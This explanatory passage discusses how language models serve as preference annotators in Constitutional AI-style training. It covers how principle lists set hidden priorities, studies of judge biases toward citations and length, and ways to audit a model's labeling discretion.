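Developers can also replace the annotator with a language model, as in Constitutional AI. In the original 2022 version, the model compares two responses under one principle drawn at random, so no single comparison involves a conflict between principles. Across many similar pairs, how often a response gets the label depends on how many principles favor it. If three principles favor response A and one favors B, A gets the label about 75% of the time. Adding a near-copy of the principle that favors B lowers this to 60%, so the wording and length of the list set priorities that nobody has stated.

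Bell and colleagues used a version of this method in 2026 to train two Mistral-7B models, one on each constitution. GPT-4.1-mini labeled 4,000 pairs for each constitution and had no option to answer "neither". It failed to choose in only 24 cases for one constitution and 26 for the other, under 1%, even though some principles, such as one about paragraphs, can hardly settle most questions of harm. The researchers then gave both models 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of responses from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% from the other. The content of the rules can evidently matter a great deal, even when a model applies them.

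Some recent methods give the labeling model little guidance. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) has a model discuss the harmlessness of two responses and then pick the more harmless one. The discussion provides a written rationale for each label, but the prompt doesn't define harmlessness, so the model relies on the definition it learned in training. More detailed guidelines seem to help. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), giving models the original human guidelines improved performance on every dataset and with every model tested. The researchers then refined the guidelines by examining where the models' labels differed from the expected ones.

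Models also agree with each other more often than people do. In *TaP* (2025), model annotators agreed on more than 90% of 300 pairs, well above the rate for human annotators, and matched human labels on roughly 80% to 90%. Such agreement doesn't show that annotators, whether human or model, follow a stated criterion.

Buyl and colleagues object that this approach moves discretion from people to the model. Coyne's analysis supports part of the objection. The developers choose the principles, and because these are more specific than "avoid harm", they reflect some of the developers' intentions. But how the principles are interpreted in each case depends on patterns the model learned from its training data, which may reflect moral reasoning, community standards or a mixture.

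Hou and colleagues told four models to judge scientific answers by relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations. The instructions didn't specify what "appropriate" meant, and each model weighed citations differently. On the same SciArena pairs, a one-standard-deviation lead in the number of citations lowered a response's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic and 2.1 points with Llama 3.3, and had no significant effect with Gemma 3 or Qwen3. For people, the drop was 3.5 points.

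Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer responses, but adding a sentence against length bias changed at most 3% of any model's decisions. Asking the models to reason step by step before choosing changed at most 16%.

Still, a model's discretion is easier to examine than a crowdworker's. Researchers can rerun the same pair at little cost with the principles reworded, the order reversed or one rule removed, and the model won't remember its earlier answer. They can also record a vote under every principle, which would show conflicts before any label enters the training data. Because models apply some principles unreliably, developers could then send the conflicts, the undecided pairs and a random sample of the rest to people who know the guidelines.
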